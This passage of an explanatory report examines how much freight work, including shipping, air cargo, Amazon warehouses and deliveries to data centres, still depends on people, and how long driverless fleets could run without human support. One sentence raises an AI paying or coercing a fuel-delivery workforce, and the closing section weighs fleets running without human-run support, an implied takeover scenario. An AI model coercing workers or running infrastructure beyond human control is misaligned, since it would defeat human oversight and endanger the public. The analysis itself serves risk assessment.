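Ships with no one aboard carry little or no freight. Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre Norwegian vessel, surveys the seabed and needs 75% fewer crew than the large ship it replaces. The Eidsvaag Pioner test is more typical of cargo shipping. The ship undocked, sailed 160 nautical miles and avoided other vessels by itself, but kept its crew for safety and legal reasons (gCaptain's *Fish farm support vessel completes complex autonomous voyage in Norway*).

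### The international code for autonomous ships

The IMO, the United Nations agency that sets the rules for shipping, has a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships, the MASS Code (for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships). It took effect on 1 July 2026. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) gives the timetable.

- In December 2026, the IMO's safety committee was due to start planning how to collect experience with the voluntary code.
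- In 2028, work on a mandatory version should begin.
- By 1 July 2030, governments should adopt it.
- On 1 January 2032, it should take effect.

The international safety code for autonomous ships keeps a human master responsible for the ship at all times, but the master may be ashore, so this rule doesn't prevent a ship from sailing with no one aboard. A draft of the code also covered remotely operated and autonomous ships that carry crew, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. The number of ships certified under the code would therefore not show how many are uncrewed.

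### One pilot, a remote pilot or none

In one-pilot flight, a single pilot sits in the cockpit. In remotely piloted flight, the pilot is on the ground and can command the aircraft throughout. In autonomous flight, software makes the decisions and no pilot needs to step in. Companies often call a remotely piloted aircraft "autonomous" if it flies most of the route by itself.

Two pilots fly a large freighter, and long flights carry three or four so they can take turns sleeping. A freighter carrying 100 tonnes at 850 km/h with four pilots uses about 47 crew-hours per million tonne-kilometres, less than a tenth of a truck's figure. A Cessna Caravan, a small propeller plane that parcel carriers already fly with one pilot, uses about 2,600 because it carries only 1.3 tonnes at 300 km/h. Removing the pilot therefore saves the most labour per tonne-kilometre on small aircraft, which carry very little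 of the world's air freight.

Airlines and manufacturers have been more interested in reducing crews on large aircraft. One proposal would let a single pilot fly the cruise while the other rests, and another would put only one pilot aboard. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of both and published the results in 2025. The researchers could not show that resting one pilot during the cruise was as safe as keeping two at the controls with current cockpits. They worried that the lone pilot might fall ill or fall asleep, that nobody would catch that pilot's mistakes, and that the resting pilot might wake too groggy to help in an emergency. Flying the whole trip with one pilot is harder still, since there is no second pilot to help. EASA turned to cockpit technology that could first make two-pilot flights safer.

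Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, is automating the Caravan. In November 2023 one of its planes taxied, took off, flew for 12 minutes and landed with nobody aboard, while a remote pilot supervised from about 50 miles away. By 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration had accepted the company's plan for certifying the system but had not certified it. With one remote pilot for each aircraft, the company would save pilot time only on the ground, since a remote pilot can finish one flight and start another from a different airport.

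Chinese manufacturers are building larger unmanned freighters. The SA750U, which first flew in 2024, can carry about 3.2 tonnes, and the Changying-8, which first flew in May 2025, can carry about 3.5 tonnes. Both were in flight testing in mid-2025. The smaller FH-98 carried parcels for SF Express in a 2020 trial in Ningxia and Inner Mongolia. A payload of 3.5 tonnes is enough for two or three full racks of AI servers and is much larger than a delivery drone's, but a large freighter carries nearly thirty times as much.

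Moving pilots to the ground loses less ability to make repairs than moving a ship's engineers ashore, because pilots can't repair an engine in flight and aircraft mechanics already work at airports. An unmanned cargo aircraft that diverts to a remote airstrip would still have to wait for a mechanic to arrive, and for someone to unload it.

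## Warehouses and the number of robots per employee

Most cargo that arrives by train, ship or aircraft goes into a warehouse, where people have usually done nearly all the handling. The most quoted measure of how far machines have taken over this work is a company's number of robots per employee. Amazon is the best company to apply it to because it announces robot totals and reports its headcount every quarter.

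| Year | Robots | Employees | Robots per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 200,000 | 798,000 | 0.25 |
| 2021 | 350,000 | 1,608,000 | 0.22 |
| 2022 | 520,000 | 1,541,000 | 0.34 |
| 2023 | 750,000 | 1,525,000 | 0.49 |
| 2024 | 750,000 | 1,556,000 | 0.48 |
| 2025 | 1,000,000 | 1,546,000 | 0.65 |
| 2026 | Over 1,000,000 | 1,595,000 | At least 0.63 |

The robot totals are round numbers reported by Amazon. The headcounts are for the end of the year through 2024 and for the end of June after that. The last two headcounts come from Amazon's quarterly results (2026).

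Amazon's number of robots per employee fell between 2019 and 2021 because the company doubled its staff during the pandemic while adding 150,000 robots. The dip in 2026 probably isn't real. Amazon announced its millionth robot in mid-2025, according to Quartz's *Amazon now has 1 million robots*, and in October 2026 its robotics chief, Scott Dresser, still gave the total only as over a million. Koetsier (2026), in *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*, guesses that it could be 1.5 million, which would make the ratio 0.94. Amazon had expected to have as many robots as staff by 2027, according to The Independent's *Amazon expects to have as many robots as human staff by 2027*. That meant adding more than 500,000 robots in about 18 months, when the previous 250,000 had taken nearly two years.

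### What the ratio leaves out

Most of Amazon's robots are low machines that drive under a shelf, lift it and carry it to a worker. Amazon got the design when it bought the robot maker Kiva in 2012. One model, Hercules, carries about 567 kg and stands about 20 cm high. Only a few thousand of the robots are arms that can pick up a product or a parcel, according to 虎嗅's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). Amazon expects to more than double that number in 2026. If it went from 5,000 arms to 10,000, robots per employee would rise by only about 0.003, even though this is the change that matters most for handling.

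Floor robots mainly replace walking. If a picker spends 20 seconds walking and 10 seconds reaching into the shelf for each item, they can pick 120 items an hour. If robots bring the shelves, the picker can do 360, but a person still picks every item.

The headcount is also a poor measure of the warehouse workforce. It included roughly 350,000 office staff before Amazon cut about 30,000 of those jobs in late 2025 and early 2026. It excludes temporary workers and the roughly 390,000 drivers employed by Amazon's delivery contractors. Removing the office staff raises the 2026 ratio to about 0.78 robots per employee, and then adding the drivers lowers it to 0.60.

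Amazon says robots assist nearly 75% of its deliveries, but this figure is no better than the number of robots per employee as a measure of human labour. A parcel can count if a robot moved it at any point, even if people did everything else.

### A parcel's path in 2026

| Step | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Unload | Conveyors and forklifts move boxes and pallets | Lift loose boxes out of the lorry, open them and check the contents |
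| Stow | Vulcan arms fill some shelves at a few sites | Put most items on the shelves |
| Store | Floor robots carry the shelves | Clear dropped items and repair robots |
| Pick | Floor robots bring the shelf, and Vulcan picks some items | Pick most items |
| Pack | Machines fold a box or bag around some orders | Pack the rest and feed the machines |
| Sort | Robin arms lift parcels off a conveyor, Cardinal arms stack them in carts, and floor robots move them | Deal with parcels the arms can't handle |
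| Load | Floor robots bring parcels to the dock | Put them on the lorry |

Picking and stowing are two of the most common jobs in Amazon's warehouses (Fortune, 2025), so tests of robots that do them are the most useful evidence about labour.

The hard part of stowing is fitting an item into a crowded fabric compartment with elastic bands across the front. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes Amazon's method. A person takes items out of a crate, checks them and puts them on a conveyor. Cameras then detect gaps behind the bands, and software matches an item to a gap. One machine pulls the bands aside while an arm pushes the existing contents over with a metal plank and feeds the new item in.

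Amazon designed its stowing robots to stow 80% of its items at 300 an hour. In March 2025 they averaged 224 an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. In a recent batch of 100,000 attempts, 85.9% succeeded. In another 9.3%, the robot kept hold of the item and could try again. The other 4.8% went wrong, usually because something fell on the floor, and the robot damaged goods in about one attempt in 400.

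One person feeds three of these robots, so the three together stow about 670 items per hour of that person's work, 2.8 times as many as someone stowing by hand. But at the reported failure rate, they also fail about 38 times an hour. If each failure takes someone a minute to fix, output drops to about 410 items per hour of work, or 1.7 times the manual rate. Counting the items people drop would raise the advantage a little, while counting repairs to the robots would lower it.

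Picking is harder because the robot has to find a particular item, which may be behind or under other things. *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, reports a trial in a working warehouse where software chose requests that looked suitable for the robot. The robot received 6,561 requests from January to March 2025.

- It gave up on 1,270 of them, or 19.4%, before trying to extract the item, usually because it couldn't identify the item or find a safe way to grip it. Before the researchers added the software filter, it had failed to plan a pick more than 60% of the time.
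- It tried to extract 5,157 items and succeeded with 4,690, which is 90.9% of attempts but only 71.5% of requests.
- In 121 of the failures it pulled out more than one item.

The researchers expect the filter to pass at most 80% of customer requests. At that level and the trial's success rate, the robot would complete about 57% of all requests, and people would have to do the other 43%. When the robot gives up, a floor robot has to carry the whole shelf to a person, which could add to congestion.

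The trial robot worked about six hours each weekday and completed roughly 12 picks an hour. That rate is a poor measure of its top speed because the station was new and handled only selected requests. Amazon claims that Vulcan can handle about three quarters of the company's products. Vulcan's first sites were in Spokane and Hamburg, and Dresser expects wider use in 2027.

Amazon's Sparrow arm also handles individual products, mainly to consolidate leftover stock so that storage containers go back full. Amazon has advertised that Sparrow can handle 200 million different products, but there seems to be no public figure for its speed or success rate.

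Robin's task is easier because it lifts packed parcels. In a test of about 1.16 million picks per method, a learned model succeeded 93.73% of the time and the best hand-written rules 92.28%. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) later reported about 20% fewer failed picks in tests covering 2 million picks. A failed pick also matters less here, because Robin can often try again while the parcel is still on the conveyor.

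Packing machines need fewer people per parcel but still need some. In 2019, the press reported that Amazon was adding machines that build a box around each order and pack 600 to 700 boxes an hour, four or five times as many as a human packer. One person loaded the orders, another supplied cardboard and glue, and a technician cleared jams. With two people at each machine, the number of boxes per person is closer to double that of manual packing.

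An announcement is weak evidence that a robot is in regular use. Amazon introduced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms, in October 2025 but had stopped using it by 25 February 2026, according to an update to Greenawalt (2025), *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology*.

### Measures that count work

Labour hours per package would be a much better measure of automation than robots per employee. It should include the hours of temporary staff, maintenance crews and contractors, and should cover the same steps at every site. Amazon doesn't publish this figure.

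Packages per employee is easier to calculate than robots per employee but can be just as misleading. The Wall Street Journal calculated in 2025 that Amazon itself shipped about 3,870 packages per employee each year, up from about 175 in 2015. In 2015 Amazon gave most of its parcels to other carriers. It has since built its own delivery network, and the contracted drivers who do much of that work aren't in the headcount. A large part of the increase must come from the move to this network.

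Paid units per employee can at least be calculated from Amazon's published results. Paid units are items sold, including those from outside sellers.

| Quarter | Growth in paid units over a year | Growth in employees | Growth in units per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| April to June 2025 | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| July to September 2025 | 11% | 2% | 9% |
| October to December 2025 | 12% | 1% | 11% |
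| January to March 2026 | 15% | 1.0% | 14% |
| April to June 2026 | 17% | 3.2% | 13% |

The last row overstates Amazon's gain because its Prime Day sale fell in the second quarter in most large countries in 2026 but in the third quarter in 2025, according to Amazon's third-quarter results. The first quarter of 2026 is a fairer test, and its 14% gain is large for one year.

The gain in warehouse labour productivity was probably smaller. Amazon's online-store sales grew 9% that quarter at constant exchange rates while units grew 15%, so the average item got cheaper, and several cheap items often share a box. Paid units also include digital goods, which nobody picks or packs. Cuts in office jobs also contributed to the overall gain.

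Amazon's spending is another check on the labour saving. Its fulfilment costs, which are mostly for warehouses and customer service, rose 11% in the first quarter while units rose 15%, so the cost per unit fell by about 3.5%. Without the weaker dollar, it would have fallen by perhaps another point or two. Shipping costs per unit hardly changed. Robots cost money and wages rise, so the cost per unit should fall by less than the labour does, but a drop this small is still hard to reconcile with a 14% saving in labour across the whole operation.

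### The plans in the press and what happened next

In October 2025 the New York Times described internal documents from Amazon's robotics team. According to *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (Nusca, 2025), the main targets were to avoid hiring 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, save about 30 cents on each item and eventually automate 75% of operations. The Times also reported that executives hoped to keep the American workforce flat while doubling sales by 2033, which would remove the need for more than 600,000 hires.

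Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy, and pointed to its plan to hire 250,000 people for the holidays. In 2026 it planned to hire 300,000 seasonal workers in the United States, a fifth more than the year before (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*).

Amazon's permanent headcount also rose, from 1,578,000 in September 2025 to 1,595,000 in June 2026, despite the office cuts. This doesn't show that Amazon dropped the plan, because the plan was about people it would not need to hire. If units per employee had stayed at the early 2025 level, Amazon would have needed about 1,794,000 employees in March 2026, 219,000 more than it had. That gap is already larger than the 160,000 in the documents, though the 219,000 is a worldwide figure and includes gains unrelated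 to robots.

### Shreveport

The fairest test compares the staff that two similar sites need for the same output, and Amazon's warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, comes closest to allowing that comparison. It opened in 2024 with eight robot systems, including Sparrow and the storage system Sequoia, which can hold 30 million products, according to Fortune (2024).

The Times reported that Amazon's Shreveport warehouse needed a quarter fewer workers than it would have without automation, and that Amazon expected the reduction to reach about half in 2026. The warehouse had around 2,000 workers and at least 160 robot technicians. Without automation it would have needed about 2,700 workers, so automation removed roughly 700 jobs. Amazon says such sites need 30% more maintenance and engineering staff, but on these numbers that is only about 40 extra jobs.

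The same documents described Amazon's plan to refit a warehouse near Atlanta that had about 4,000 workers. The refitted warehouse would handle 10% more items with up to 1,200 fewer people, cutting staff per item by up to 36%. Both comparisons depend on Amazon's own estimates of how many workers it would otherwise have needed, and the Atlanta one is only a forecast.

Amazon's Shreveport warehouse also shows that robots per employee can be a poor measure of automation. The Times reported about 1,000 robots there, or roughly 0.5 per worker, which is below Amazon's average even though the site is one of its most automated. Fortune describes thousands of mobile robots in Sequoia alone, so the ratio could be well above 1, depending on what counts as a robot.

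### Warehouses described as running without people

In 2018 the Chinese retailer JD.com had a Shanghai warehouse that could process 200,000 orders a day with four employees, all of whom looked after the robots. The warehouse mainly handled goods in regularly shaped boxes, such as phones, which are far easier to grip than the items on an Amazon shelf. JD still employed more than half a million people in the mid-2020s, many of them couriers and warehouse workers, so the Shanghai site is not representative of its network.

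Grocery warehouses are harder to automate because they handle soft fruit and bottles as well as boxes. Ocado, a British online grocer, uses robots that run on a grid above stacks of crates, and robotic arms that pick some of the products. In 2025 it reported that a 50-item order took about 10 minutes of human work, down from 25 in 2012. That is about 300 items per hour of work. An Amazon worker stows 243 items an hour, and stowing is just one of the steps. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because Ocado has a much smaller range of products and packs many items into each order.

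Automated warehouses also need steady demand, because they cost nearly as much to own when half idle as when busy. Operators of conventional warehouses can cut shifts when demand falls. In November 2025 the American supermarket chain Kroger announced that it would close three warehouses that used Ocado's automated system.

Amazon has dismissed the idea of a "lights-out" warehouse with nobody inside, according to Fortune. It has a public-relations reason to do so, but it also has a good technical reason, because its picking robot handed back 19.4% of requests.

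### Jobs and injuries

Independent research on how robots affect jobs mostly concerns factories. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that each industrial robot added in the United States between 1990 and 2007 removed about 3.3 jobs. That estimate can't be applied to warehouses, because a robot that carries shelves is not equivalent to a welding arm in a car plant. For Amazon's million robots, it would give a loss of 3.3 million jobs, twice as many as the company has.

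The evidence on injuries is better. A 2025 study in the *ILR Review* found that severe injuries were 40% lower at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its conventional ones, while minor injuries were 77% higher, according to IT之家's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026). The study also analysed Reddit posts in which workers described the robotic sites as physically easier but more mentally draining, because the work was faster and more repetitive.

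Robots raise total injuries if fewer than about two thirds of injuries at a conventional site are severe, because the increase in minor injuries then outweighs the drop in severe ones. This may help explain why the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, found higher overall injury rates at robotic sites in data for 2017 to 2020. Amazon called such findings flawed and outdated, and says its recorded incident rate has fallen 43% since 2019, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026). That figure covers all of Amazon's operations, so it can't show whether robots caused the decline.

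## Following one shipment from end to end

A shipment usually travels on several vehicles and stops at several buildings, of which a warehouse like Amazon's is only one. An auditor of a supply line lists each leg (one trip on one vehicle) and each handling job before, between and after the legs. For each leg, they record the mode of transport and whether anyone already sells driverless service on that kind of route. For each handling job, they record who does it and whether a machine on the market could do it instead. They then estimate the hours of human work the shipment takes. For example, a pump that fills one of a truck's 20 pallet spaces accounts for a twentieth of the driver's time.

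The three audits below count a leg as having a driverless option if a company runs a driverless service commercially on similar roads with similar cargo, even in another country. This overstates how many driverless options exist on the actual routes.

### Robots that unload, load and refuel

The best evidence on handling robots comes from trailer unloading. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, a wheeled base with an arm that grips boxes by suction, drives into a trailer and puts the boxes on a conveyor. Stretch robots have unloaded more than 50 million boxes and now handle about 800,000 a week for customers such as DHL, Gap and Maersk, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026).

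Reports of the unloading robot's speed range from up to 500 boxes an hour in DHL Group's annual report to 700 in Automated Warehouse's *From case unloading to picking and beyond with DHL and Boston Dynamics*. ChannelNews' *DHL Rolls Out Robot That Can Unload Trucks Twice as Fast* gives about 580 at a site in Ohio, nearly double a person's rate. If a person unloads 300 boxes an hour, the worldwide fleet does the work of only about 67 full-time people.

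DHL has signed a memorandum to deploy more than 1,000 additional Stretch robots by 2030, according to Automated Warehouse's *DHL buying 1,000+ Stretch robots from Boston Dynamics*. If each robot unloaded 500 boxes an hour for 40 hours a week, 1,000 robots would unload 20 million boxes a week, 25 times the current total.

Warehouse staff still use a tablet to move the Stretch robot to the dock door. Stretch accepts only rectangular cardboard boxes with sides between 15 and 91 cm, according to Boston Dynamics (2026), and lifts up to 23 kg. It can't unload a server rack or a heavy pump.

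Two other companies, Pickle and Ambi, have linked a trailer-unloading robot to one that stacks packages. Evertiq's *Ambi, Pickle deliver integrated physical AI solution for logistics* (2026) calls this a deployment, but Automation World's *Ambi Robotics, Pickle Robot Company Integrate Robotic Systems* (2026) says the aim is to demonstrate the technology to warehouse operators, so the project is weak evidence of routine use. For whole pallets, companies can buy driverless forklifts that unload trailers, or conveyors that move a full load in minutes but must be installed in both the trailer floor and the dock.

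Legged robots are at an earlier stage. The logistics company GXO is putting Agility Robotics' humanoids into two more American warehouses (Peachey, 2026, *Humanoid robot deployment expands to two more GXO warehouses*). Boston Dynamics has tested its four-legged Spot on a parcel route, but a delivery driver went along (TechSpot, 2026, *Boston Dynamics tests Spot as a delivery assistant that carries packages*).

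Securing cargo is harder to automate than moving it. People strap, chain or brace most loads by hand, and the right method depends on the shape of the goods and the fixing points in the vehicle. Refuelling is easier to automate because the filler is always in roughly the same place. Companies have tested robotic arms that refuel cars at filling stations, and one manufacturer sells a robot that refuels mine haul trucks. These robots fill a vehicle's own tank, which is a different job from emptying a fuel tanker into a building's storage.

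### AI chips from Taiwan to an American data centre

On the usual route, TSMC makes the wafers in Taiwan, a packaging plant joins the finished chips to their memory, and a server factory builds them into racks. Freight companies then fly or ship the racks to America and truck them to the data centre.

*Dimerco lists six supply chain pressures shaping AI logistics* (PortCalls) mentions one project with 320 server racks. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips weighs 1.36 tonnes (TechRadar, *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like*), so 320 of them would weigh about 435 tonnes, more than four loads for a large freighter. Flights from Asia to the United States are about 90% full (STAT Times, *Is AI boom redrawing the global air freight map?*), so there is little spare room.

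Some chips take a different route. TSMC has reportedly flown chips made in Arizona back to Taiwan for packaging, which adds a Pacific crossing (TweakTown's *TSMC Arizona chips being flown back to TSMC in Taiwan*). Dell assembled and tested an early rack for the cloud company CoreWeave in the United States, so the finished rack didn't have to cross an ocean.

The next table follows ten racks, enough for one truck.

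| Stage | Who does it now | Machine option in commercial use? | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load wafers at the chip plant | Dock staff | Partly, for pallets | 1 |
| Truck to the packaging plant | Driver | Yes | 2 |
| Unload wafers and load packaged chips | Plant staff | Partly, for pallets | 2 |
| Truck to the server factory | Driver | Yes | 2 |
| Unload chips and load finished racks | Factory staff | No | 6 |
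| Truck to the airport | Driver | Yes | 2 |
| Strap racks to aircraft pallets and load them | Cargo handlers | No | 10 |
| Flight to the United States | Pilots | No | 8 |
| Unload the aircraft and load a truck | Cargo handlers | No | 10 |
| Truck to the data centre | Driver | Yes | 5 |
| Unload the racks and move them into place | Installation crew | No | 20 |
| Connect the fibre | Two technicians per rack | No | 56 |
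| Total | | | 124 |

The truck legs are marked "yes" because Gatik, an American company, runs driverless trucks on regional routes every day, according to FleetOwner's *Gatik begins fully driverless refrigerated trucking operations at scale* (2026). The fibre hours come from Introl's *Why the NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 (Blackwell Ultra) Matters*, which says an experienced two-person crew takes 2.8 hours per rack. Introl sells such installations, and its figure is for factory-made cables. The flight figure is based on four pilots, 13 hours and a 16% share of the cargo. The other hours are rough assumptions. They count a whole truck's driving time for every road leg, although the chips for ten racks would fill only a corner of the truck, so they overstate the driving.

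Four of the five legs have a driverless option, but five of the seven handling jobs have no machine option. Automating all the truck driving would remove 11 of the 124 hours, or 9%. Removing the pilots as well would bring the saving to 15%. Even if the audit stopped before the fibre work, driving would be only 16% of the hours.

The last few metres can be the most awkward part of the journey. Introl's *GB200 NVL72 Deployment* describes crews moving equipment with hydraulic lifts, sometimes after removing door frames or walls, and reinforcing floors with steel plates. A new building can avoid this with wide doors and strong floors. The rack's design also simplifies some later work, because the power, coolant and data connectors engage when someone slides a tray in. A robot could probably learn to insert trays much sooner than to cable the rest of the room because the connection is standardised,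 much as standard boxes made wafer handling easy to automate in chip plants.

Racks are only a small part of what a new data centre receives. FedEx's *Inside The AI Data Center Supply Chain* puts deliveries during construction at 500 to 1,000 a day. If each one takes someone half an hour to receive, that is 250 to 500 hours of work a day, not counting installation.

### Diesel from a terminal to backup generators

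Diesel has a shorter route. A refinery or pipeline supplies a fuel terminal, and a tanker loads there and drives to the data centre, where the fuel goes into storage tanks. Pumps then move it to the generators automatically, as Mansfield Energy's *The Fuel Equation Behind Data Center Reliability* describes.

Amazon's *AZ Diesel Delivery (Fill) For stand-alone Main Tanks*, a procedure in an Irish environmental licence file, shows how much of the unloading depends on people.

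1. Workers inspect the area, cover nearby storm drains, and put mats under the pipe joints in case of a spill.
2. A data centre employee unlocks the fuel panel and checks the drip tray.
3. The delivery worker removes the cap and connects the hose with the valve closed.
4. The employee reads the tank levels and agrees the volume with the driver.
5. The delivery worker opens the valve, and the employee watches the levels so that the tanks don't overflow.

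American law also requires people at this stage. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Carriage by Public Highway*, a qualified person must attend a tanker while it loads and unloads, either from within 25 feet or, with suitable equipment, from a remote control station. Remote loading also requires shut-off valves that work from the control station, a containment area for spills, and a person to inspect the truck before it leaves. A third option is to use a hose that shuts off automatically within a second of breaking and have someone check at least once an hour.

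A remote attendant may not be enough when the diesel is unloaded at the data centre. Diesel usually counts as a combustible liquid, and eCFR's *Class 3 (flammable liquid) materials* requires the attendant unloading such a liquid to stay within 25 feet of the hose and 150 feet of the tanker, and to look at both the tanker and the receiving tank every five minutes.

According to PHMSA, the federal hazardous-materials regulator, the carrier no longer has to attend the unloading once it has left the trailer on the customer's premises and driven the tractor away. A driverless tractor could therefore deliver a tank trailer and leave, though the customer would still need someone to connect the hose.

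*California sets rules for driverless trucking* (Cannon, 2026) reports that the state's 2026 rules bar driverless trucks from carrying placarded hazardous materials and from bulk liquid work. The driverless services that Aurora, Kodiak and Gatik run elsewhere carry general freight, food or sand. Sand is a much easier bulk load than diesel because it falls from an overhead silo into the trailer, and Aurora's trucks can position themselves under the silo, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Diesel needs a sealed connection, and a small mistake can cause a fire or a spill.

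The table assumes an 8,000-gallon tanker, a one-hour drive each way and an hour to unload.

| Stage | Who does it now | Machine option in commercial use? | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the tanker | Driver | No, someone must attend or inspect | 0.5 |
| Drive to the data centre and back | Driver | No for fuel, though yes for other freight | 2 |
| Inspect the site, agree the volume and connect the hose | Driver and data centre employee | No | 1 |
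| Empty the tanker | Driver and data centre employee | No, the pump needs attendants | 2 |
| Move fuel to the generators | Pumps | Yes | 0 |
| Total | | | 5.5 |

Driverless tankers would remove 36% of the work, but that share depends heavily on how fast the fuel is unloaded. Data Center Frontier's *Fuel Resiliency Demands More Than Just a Fuel Supplier*, a sponsored article, says a metered pump truck may unload only 2,000 gallons an hour. At that rate, the same fuel would take four hours to unload, and driving would be 17% of the work.

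Data centres typically store about 48 hours of diesel, according to Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel*, and a 500-megawatt site would burn 873,600 gallons a day. Delivering that much would take 109 tankers a day, or one every 13 minutes. Based on the hours in the table, the deliveries would need about 50 drivers and handlers a day on 12-hour shifts, or 32 people if the trucks drove themselves. Enchanted Rock sells a rival kind of backup power, so it has a reason to make diesel look impractical, but its fuel consumption figure is normal for generators of that size.

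Mansfield, a fuel seller, cites a McKinsey estimate that running all of Northern Virginia's data centres on diesel would take 40 trucks an hour. At the same rate, that would require about 440 people a day, or 280 if the trucks drove themselves. Anyone who thinks an AI could pay or coerce a workforce should worry about how small these numbers are. But these people would have to know the job and live nearby, and the count leaves out everyone who runs the refineries, pipelines and terminals.

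The deliveries may also be most urgent in bad weather. During severe cold in January 2026, the US Department of Energy authorised grid operators to order data centres to switch to their backup generators as a last resort (Bloomberg, *Diesel Poised to Rise as Grids Look for Data Center Backup Power*, 2026). Driverless trucks have driven very little on icy roads.

### A replacement pump from factory to plant room

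The third case is a typical route for a coolant pump, shipped on a pallet from a factory in Houston to a data centre near Dallas. The longest leg already has a driverless service. Bot Auto carried an ordinary commercial load between the two areas with nobody in the cab, leaving a truck park in Houston at 1:16 a.m. and reaching a stop south of Dallas at 4:57 a.m. (CCJ's *No driver, no remote pilot, no problem*). The run did not start at a factory or end at a data centre, so the goods would still have needed a local truck at each end.

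| Stage | Who does it now | Machine option in commercial use? | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack and load the pump | Factory staff | Partly, for pallets | 0.5 |
| Truck to the Houston freight terminal | Driver | Yes | 0.25 |
| Change trucks in Houston | Terminal staff | Partly, for pallets | 0.1 |
| Overnight truck to Dallas | Driver | Yes | 0.2 |
| Change trucks in Dallas | Terminal staff | Partly, for pallets | 0.1 |
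| Truck to the data centre | Driver | Yes | 0.5 |
| Unload the pump and take it to the plant room | Data centre staff | No | 0.5 |
| Drain the pipes, swap the pump, refill and test | Two technicians | No | 8 |
| Total | | | 10.15 |

All three legs have a driverless option, but automating them would remove only 0.95 hours, or 9% of the work. The hours are assumptions, and the result depends mostly on how long the part takes to fit. If the part were a filter that someone could change in half an hour, driving would be 36% of the work. If the data centre sent for the pump by special van, one person's four hours of driving would be about 31%.

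A transformer component would be harder. Installing a new bushing, the insulated fitting that carries current into the transformer, can take a crane, a specialist crew and several days. If the whole transformer has failed, the replacement is usually an oversize load, which California also bars driverless trucks from carrying.

### Why the average hides the weak point

| Shipment | Legs with a driverless option | Handling jobs with no machine option | Work saved by automating all truck driving |
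|---|---|---|---|
| Ten server racks | 4 of 5 | 5 of 7 | 9% |
| One tanker of diesel | 0 of 1 | 3 of 4 | 36% |
| One pump | 3 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 9% |

Across the three shipments, seven of the nine legs (78%) have a driverless option, but none of the shipments could arrive and start working without people. Driverless trucks would save the largest share of labour on the diesel shipment, the only one that can't yet use them.

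A supply line can deliver only as much as its slowest step allows. Data Center Frontier's hypothetical campus has more than 60 generators that together burn over 7,000 gallons an hour. If the campus has enough attendants to unload three pump trucks at a time, at 2,000 gallons an hour each, then 6,000 gallons an hour reach the tanks. Adding driverless trucks would not increase that rate. With 48 hours of fuel in storage, the campus could cover the shortfall for about two weeks, but it would run out in two days if there were no attendants to unload the trucks.

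Driverless trucks could still help if the shortage were in transport. The same article estimates that keeping four pump trucks unloading could take 18 to 24 trucks in rotation, partly because of the legal limits on drivers' hours. A driverless fleet could be smaller because its trucks wouldn't have to stop for drivers to rest.

Robots that usually work would also leave a long chain dependent on people. If robots did all seven handling jobs for the server racks and each job succeeded 95% of the time, only about 70% of shipments (0.95⁷) would get through without help. For the rest, someone would have to step in at the site of the failure, which could be an airport in Taiwan or a data centre in Texas.

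## Could driverless fleets keep running if human-run support stopped?

Driverless vehicles depend on support workers, such as mechanics, tow crews and mobile network engineers, as well as on the people who load and unload them. If all the support workers stopped, the loss of some services would affect a fleet within seconds, and the loss of others only after months. The table treats each loss separately for a large electric robotaxi fleet like Waymo's. Most of the times are rough estimates.

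| What stops | How long the fleet could last | Source or reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile network | Seconds to minutes | Several companies program their vehicles to pull over or stop when they lose the connection |
| Cloud servers | Minutes | Cars could finish their trips but would get no new ones |
| Traffic signals | Hours or longer | Waymo's cars crossed over 7,000 dark signals in one day, with some human help |
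| Remote helpers | Hours to days | In California a car makes an assisted stop about once a day |
| Electricity | About a day | At 190 miles a day, a car uses most of a full charge |
| Depot staff | About a day | People plug the cars in |
| Permits | Until a regulator acts, then no time at all | California's freeway ban in November 2026 |
| Tow trucks | Weeks | Stranded cars pile up, as the wear-out example below shows |
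| Tyres and sensors | Weeks to months | The same example |
| Spare parts | Weeks to months | This depends on how many the depots stock |
| Maps | Weeks to months | Most streets change slowly, but roadworks can appear overnight |
| Road repair | Months, or days after a storm | Potholes grow slowly, while floods and fallen trees block roads at once |
| Insurance | Up to a year | Policies usually run for a year, though an insurer may cancel sooner |
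| Satellite positioning | Seconds for mine trucks, perhaps indefinitely for robotaxis | Robotaxis can also find their position by matching what their sensors detect to a stored map |

Permits and insurance are legal limits, so an operator that ignored the law could keep driving without them. The dependence on mobile networks is also partly a choice. Motional told Markey that its cars stop when they lose their connection "out of an abundance of caution" and so that staff know what the fleet is doing. Zoox told him that its vehicles can drive without any link to remote staff. A company willing to accept more risk could probably keep its vehicles driving for much longer than the table suggests.

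Fleets would find it harder to run without remote helpers. At California's rate of one assisted stop every 206 miles, about 40% of cars would get through the first day without one, and almost none would get through a week. Waymo disputes how many of those stops really need a person. If only one in ten did, about half the cars would still be running after a week.

The permit row has the clearest recent evidence. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company from freeways, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in all its other cities, for the second time that year.

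### The San Francisco blackout

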